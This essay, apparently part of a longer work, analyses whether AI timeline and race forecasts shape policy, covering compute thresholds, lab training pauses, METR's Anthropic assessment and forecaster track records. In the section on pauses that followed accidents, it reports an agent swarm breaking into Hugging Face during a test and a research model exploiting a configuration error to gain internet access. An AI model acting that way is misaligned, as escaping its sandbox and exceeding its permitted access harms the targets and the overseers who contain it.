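Two recent forecasts have been central to the argument over whether predictions about AI speed up the race they describe. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence might soon follow, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. It has one ending in which the United States and China keep racing and another in which the leading American project slows down.

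Some influential people read the forecasts. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, similar to the government-led effort he had predicted. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his view of AI's future, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

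Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. *AI 2027* warns against racing, but a reader who accepts its account of a close contest can still conclude that stopping would be too risky for his own side.

None of this shows that the forecasts changed what these people did. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before either publication. The commission could have borrowed the Manhattan Project comparison from many people. Investors were already putting large sums into AI, so the growth of Aschenbrenner's fund shows that some of them agreed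 with him but not that he caused the boom.

Without these two works, readers would still have had forecasts from the heads of leading laboratories, who were giving similar dates in public and had products to sell. Readers might have relied more on those executives and paid less attention to the race with China, which an executive has less need to describe in detail.

### The charge that forecasts feed the race

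Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. They argued that such talk could create insecurity, make cooperation harder and encourage countries to cut corners on safety. They also warned that the winner of a real race might gain too much power. They recommended describing AI as a shared project instead.

Of the two, *Situational Awareness* is more open to criticism by this standard, because its argument for an American lead treats the race as unavoidable. Critics have accused it of contributing to an arms race. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described how race rhetoric could do harm, and did not measure how much it had done. A forecast published when a race is already under way may also be describing the behaviour that critics accuse it of causing.

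The missile gap suggests that silence can be dangerous too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues disagree about what makes an AI race unstable. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do and may therefore miscalculate. Brundage thinks it is the speed of the competition, which leads companies and countries to skimp on safety. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so the mere fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt an attack.

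A trusted answer to race questions would remove much of the danger if Kreps is right, but it might make things worse if Brundage is right, by revealing to rivals that they are close. By Mueller's reasoning, an answer could calm a false fear, as satellite photographs did in 1961, but it would give a well-founded fear more authority.

Careful wording may not prevent distortion. *AI 2027* explained in a front-page footnote that its authors' median dates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. Other people working on AI safety worried that readers would remember only the year in the title, and would dismiss later warnings if that year passed quietly. This resembles the confusion between possible and probable missiles. Newspapers could still print a single date even if a trusted predictor published a full probability distribution.

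### Forecasts that reached the public but not policy

A month after *AI 2027* appeared, the policy analyst Anton Leicht made the opposite complaint in *Powerless Predictions*. He argued that sophisticated AI forecasts had done remarkably little for policy work, even among the organisations closest to the forecasters. Those organisations employed people who made predictions and people who lobbied governments, but almost nobody who turned the predictions into a political strategy.

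He points to failures by safety advocates who began campaigning in 2023. He thinks they did not foresee that AI's growing economic importance would change governments' incentives, that the subject would become partisan, or that compute thresholds would become less precise, and that the forecasts of the time could have helped them. This is his own judgement, and he does not measure the forecasts' influence. Much of that campaigning came before *Situational Awareness* and all of it before *AI 2027*, so these failures provide little evidence about the effects of those two publications. The advocates may also have foreseen the trouble and lost to stronger opponents.

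Leicht thinks the forecasts did reach outsiders, with mixed results, and that the suspicion that they are self-fulfilling is well justified. His complaint is therefore compatible with the charge that they feed the race. The forecasts might have excited investors and alarmed rival governments while doing little to improve anyone's policy.

A more accurate predictor would not solve this problem by itself, since someone would still have to work out what its answers implied for a law or a treaty. Leicht wants organisations to bet on particular forecasts. An organisation that expects job losses before catastrophic misuse, for example, should build alliances with trade unions now. He thinks this preparation matters more in AI than in most fields because political opportunities appear suddenly and close quickly. If so, refusing timeline questions would do most harm to organisations that followed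 his advice, because they would have to choose a forecast without knowing how likely it was, and much less harm to those that never used forecasts.

### Whether anyone needs a better date

Some campaigners for a pause argue that people already know enough to act. They think the risk of catastrophe has been unacceptably high for years, so governments should stop frontier development now, whether the danger is two years away or ten. They think a policy that must change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. They also complain that debates about dates frighten newcomers without helping them act, and lead people to quibble over the forecast instead of discussing the risk.

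They have also seen forecasts lead people to make worse choices. Someone may abandon a project that would pay off in 2029 because the median date for dangerous AI is 2028. Suppose the project would do 10 units of good in 2029, and the alternative would do 4 units immediately. If there is a 45 per cent chance that dangerous AI will not have arrived by 2029, the slower project is worth 4.5 units on average, so it is still the better choice. The median alone doesn't show this, but the probabilities for each year would, so the example is a better argument against relying on a single date than against asking for a forecast.

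A better forecast has no value to a campaigner who would demand a pause on any plausible timeline, as in the pause example when the government was already nearly certain. But most people with the power to order a pause are not so committed. Forecasters reply that many officials do not yet believe dangerous AI could arrive within ten years, and that quantitative work has already helped persuade some of them to take the subject seriously. They add that a specific forecast can counter a vague feeling that disaster is inevitable, and that their models sometimes give later dates than the rumours at AI companies.

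The campaigners respond that dates are a poor way to persuade officials or the public, and that officials will listen once ordinary voters are worried. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, changing the date in a forecast made little difference to the public's views on policy, which gives the campaigners some support. But timelines have uses besides persuasion. A government that has already agreed to a pause must still decide how soon inspectors need to be in place and how many months it can spend negotiating with its rivals.

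## AI policy decisions since 2024 and the forecasts behind them

Since 2024, legislatures have put compute thresholds into law, two leading laboratories have held back training runs, and the United States and China have agreed to hold official talks on advanced AI. These decisions depended partly on judgments about when AI would become dangerous or who was ahead. Without a trusted predictor, the people making them relied on the size of existing models, accidents, and forecasts that often came from companies in the race.

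### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning toward that threshold.

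Legislators based these figures on the size of existing models, not on a forecast of how much computation dangerous ones would take. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, the European Commission explained that it covered the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American figure comes from an October 2023 executive order, issued when no known model had reached it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that used the same figure, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the figure but imposed lighter duties.

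*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the threshold of 10^26 (both are 90 per cent intervals). It estimates the total computing power available for AI, then divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The true numbers may well be higher, because the underlying database lists only notable models.

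A predictor that forecast only inputs could supply these figures, and a regulator could use them to decide how many inspectors to hire. But the figures don't show which models would be dangerous.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given capability. A common estimate for language models is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, but the rate is uncertain and may be rising. In November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic, the laboratory that makes Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If algorithms everywhere began to improve threefold every six months, that would be ninefold a year. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the different rates imply:

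| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The training computation needed for the capability would fall below even the EU's line in about 25 months if it shrank threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold and 13 at ninefold. In a similar case, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from the same laboratory.

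A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a roughly stable number of models, about 15 a year. A regulator's workload would be predictable, but dangerous models would fall below the threshold sooner. For example, if the largest run takes 10^27 operations, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 is exactly at the threshold. If the largest run then grows fourfold in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the capability takes only a twelfth of that.

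Revising a fixed threshold every two years might be enough if the rate of improvement is threefold a year, but at ninefold, a threshold that was right in January would be nine times too high a year later. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold and designate individual models below it. In California and New York, the legislature has to amend the law, although California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year from 2027. The two states therefore need more warning than the EU and would lose more if a predictor refused to forecast the rate of improvement.

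But a published forecast could help firms avoid regulation. Suppose a predictor announced that models trained with less than 10^26 operations would probably not be dangerous before 2029. A firm planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could cut it to just under that threshold, and if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, better algorithms would make up the difference in two months. If many firms did the same and concentrated their research on getting more from smaller runs, the forecast might itself cause dangerous models below the threshold to arrive before 2029. Firms already have a reason to stay just below any threshold, but a trusted assurance that smaller models are safe would make this easier to defend. Giving the forecast to the legislature confidentially would avoid most of the problem.

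### Limits on capability instead of computation

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were proposing laws that limit what a model can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants government to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, for which he gives no values.

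OpenAI's leaders published their own plan on the same day, 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the plan would limit how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, and raise the limit in steps as a company proves it can control the risks of each step. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

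To decide whether to block a training run, an agency has to estimate what the model will be able to do, whereas it can test a finished model against a capability threshold without a forecast. "What is the probability that this training run will produce a model able to automate AI research?" is effectively a timeline question. If a predictor refused to answer it, the agency would have to rely on the developer's own estimate or wait until the model existed and somebody could steal or misuse it.

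### Pauses that followed accidents

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August.

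The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

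Neither pause was based on a forecast. OpenAI stopped because of what its systems had done, and restarted after tightening its controls. Knowing the probability that dangerous AI would arrive by 2028 would not have helped it determine whether its network was secure. If every pause were like this, AI governance would lose very little if a trusted predictor refused timeline questions. But waiting until something goes wrong before pausing works only if the first serious accident does limited damage, and nobody can know that without some forecast of how capable the next systems will be.

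### Pauses that depended on forecasts

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead. A trusted predictor could check that judgment, but not if it refused questions about the race.

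In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down. He cited an accident, the attack on Hugging Face, and a trend, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought this ability had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Given both, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

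Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems follow human intentions more reliably. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about such problems from the weaker models of that time. In his view, then, slowing down helps only once models are advanced enough to study and before they become too dangerous to control. He had no source that his rivals trusted for when models would become that dangerous.

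On 30 November, Amodei then announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That reasoning involves a forecast that the next model will need more protection than the last.

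A critic points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned putting off a training run for more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. METR published its findings later, on 5 November, so the publication cannot have caused the decision, although Anthropic already had the data METR was studying.

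### What the delays would achieve

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic can continue most of its research on existing models while it waits. He suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

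He gives similar estimates for waiting periods, during which a laboratory may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
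| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A legislature could use conditional forecasts like these. They are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. On these estimates, Amodei's legal waiting period would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of the extra year or two he wants before AI research is automated. He also proposes other restrictions, so his whole plan may not fall short. But Congress would want to know how much time each measure gains, and the current estimates come from an organisation that openly favours a much longer pause.

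A trusted predictor could give Congress figures that Anthropic and its critics both accept. If a six-week waiting period gained only two days, the company might try a longer one, which would also burden it but achieve more. A ban on timeline questions would prevent the predictor from providing these figures.

### Agreements between rivals

Amodei's September essay links to a public letter also called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Pachocki had written earlier that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, as quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026).

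Amodei's plan tries to use inspection in place of guesses about whether rivals will keep their word. Outside evaluators would get roughly the access of an employee and could report whether a company was keeping its promises. This is a sensible response to the distrust in the early-warning model, where rivals believe a warning most readily when they can nearly verify the evidence. But evaluators can report only what a company is doing now, so whether it will still hold back when a competitor pulls ahead remains a race question.

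The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, encourages similar outside checks. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the laboratories are giving these evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

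The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. Before the two presidents' planned meeting in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither the incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods depends on a forecast, which may be one reason the two governments could agree on them.

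A joint slowdown would be much more demanding. In July a report covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) urged the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Whether the United States needs such a deal depends on the length of its lead. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If safety research needs the extra year or two he has in mind, a 12-month lead would cover only the low end of that range, and a 6-month lead would fall 6 to 18 months short. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, so on his view a small error in the estimated lead hardly matters.

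Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Someone with that view might not be swayed by any plausible timeline, but could be swayed by an answer to a race question. If a trusted predictor put a 90 per cent chance on the United States keeping its lead under a 90-day waiting period, that would directly address his stated concern. A 30 per cent chance would strengthen his objection, and might encourage China to speed up.

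### What METR published and what Anthropic withheld

METR's November report is an example of an outside body answering a sensitive question while withholding most of the evidence. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

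The estimate relies partly on a benchmark index that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). So the evidence for faster progress across the industry is weaker than the headline about Anthropic suggests.

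Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

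The concern resembles the case of the toxin, where the danger lies in what a reader could do with the information. The conclusion, which investors and rival governments might react to, was published in full. Someone who wanted a predictor to refuse timeline questions because the answers influence people would have withheld the conclusion instead.

Publishing the conclusion without the evidence changed some minds but not others. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier within a week. A sceptic objected that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Readers had to decide how much to trust METR, which took no payment but depends on Anthropic for access.

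A trusted predictor would face the same problem. With only public data, it would know less than METR's staff did. If Anthropic gave it the confidential data, it might answer much better, but a rival could try to work out trade secrets from a series of answers. Refusing all timeline questions would prevent this, but refusing only questions about one company's methods would also prevent it and would block far fewer useful answers.

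### How much the forecasters disagree

A government that gets no answer from a predictor can consult several published forecasts, and they differ by more than 20 years:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | During 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
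| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

The dates for Metaculus, a public forecasting website, come from its list of questions on AGI. Those from the Forecasting Research Institute come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.)

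Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using different milestones. The institute's AGI has to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project forecasts roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The timing of the forecasts matters too, because only the AI Futures Project's takes METR's report into account.

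The forecasts remain disputed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi accepts much the same evidence as the AI Futures Project but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts the whole approach. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, so his evidence and METR's concern different companies and could both be accurate.

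The choice of forecaster could decide a policy. Suppose a minister reads three sources as giving a 60, 20 and 5 per cent chance of a short timeline. The average is 28 per cent if the sources have equal weight, but 36 per cent if the first has half the weight and the others a quarter each. In the pause example, the government should continue at 28 per cent and pause at 36. A trusted predictor would help here even if it were no better than the best of the three, because the minister does not know which one that is.

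### How accurate the forecasts have been

The most important forecast dates have not arrived, so forecasters' available track records cover smaller milestones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such AI benchmarks, the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that more recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

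Forecasters who expect fast progress have also made mistakes. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared the year's results with a fast scenario he had thought fairly plausible. In that scenario, AI would by then have succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. AI had not reached that level, although progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. A later forecast of his was too low. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

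The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. At that time, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

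Kokotajlo's median thus moved at least a year earlier in less than three months. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts after new evidence, and the project explains each change. But a year is longer than many bills take to pass. The latest revision also relies heavily on METR's estimate, which implied that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. If METR overestimated the speed-up, the forecasters who used its report will all be too early. A shared predictor would make such errors more likely, but they can arise without one.

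### Laboratories that forecast their own progress

Laboratories have the best evidence about their own systems and strong reasons to present it selectively, since a forecast of rapid progress attracts investors and staff. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November, and its share price rose almost 16 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. Tech Trenches notes that funds following a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

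A laboratory may also have reasons to understate its progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 may matter to Anthropic.

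The gap between the two versions does not prove bad faith. Anthropic let METR read the private version, and such a speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff give very different impressions depending on the question. The Indian Express reported that those with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the measured pace of improvement had only about doubled.

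Amodei's forecasting record is mixed. In January, Fortune (2026) reported his forecast that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, and noted that he had been better at predicting capabilities than their effects. In March 2025 he had said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, so the forecast was late, though his company had almost reached the figure. A trusted predictor would test his forecasts, but if it stays silent, they remain among the best-informed a minister can find.

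### AI systems that already make forecasts

People can already get forecasts from AI systems without waiting for Scientist AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have learned the outcomes in training. In October 2025 the institute reported an average squared error of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. Extending the trend, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Laboratories have released much stronger models than GPT-4.5 since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

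Skill on ForecastBench may not carry over to timeline questions. The benchmark's questions mostly cover prices, statistics and news over days or months, where a system can learn from many similar events. The automation of AI research has no close precedent, and nobody can score a forecast of it until the date has passed. A government could get better evidence by testing systems on short-range questions about AI, such as next quarter's benchmark results or the size of the next large training run. A rule against answering timeline questions would probably stop a trusted predictor from building a record on these short-range questions.

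The companies in the race also make many of the strongest forecasting models. Anthropic makes Claude, so a minister who asks Claude whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI has reason to doubt the answer, and a Chinese official would have even more. These systems do not meet the standard of a trusted predictor, however accurate they become, but anyone who received "noprediction" from a trusted predictor could ask one of them the same question seconds later.
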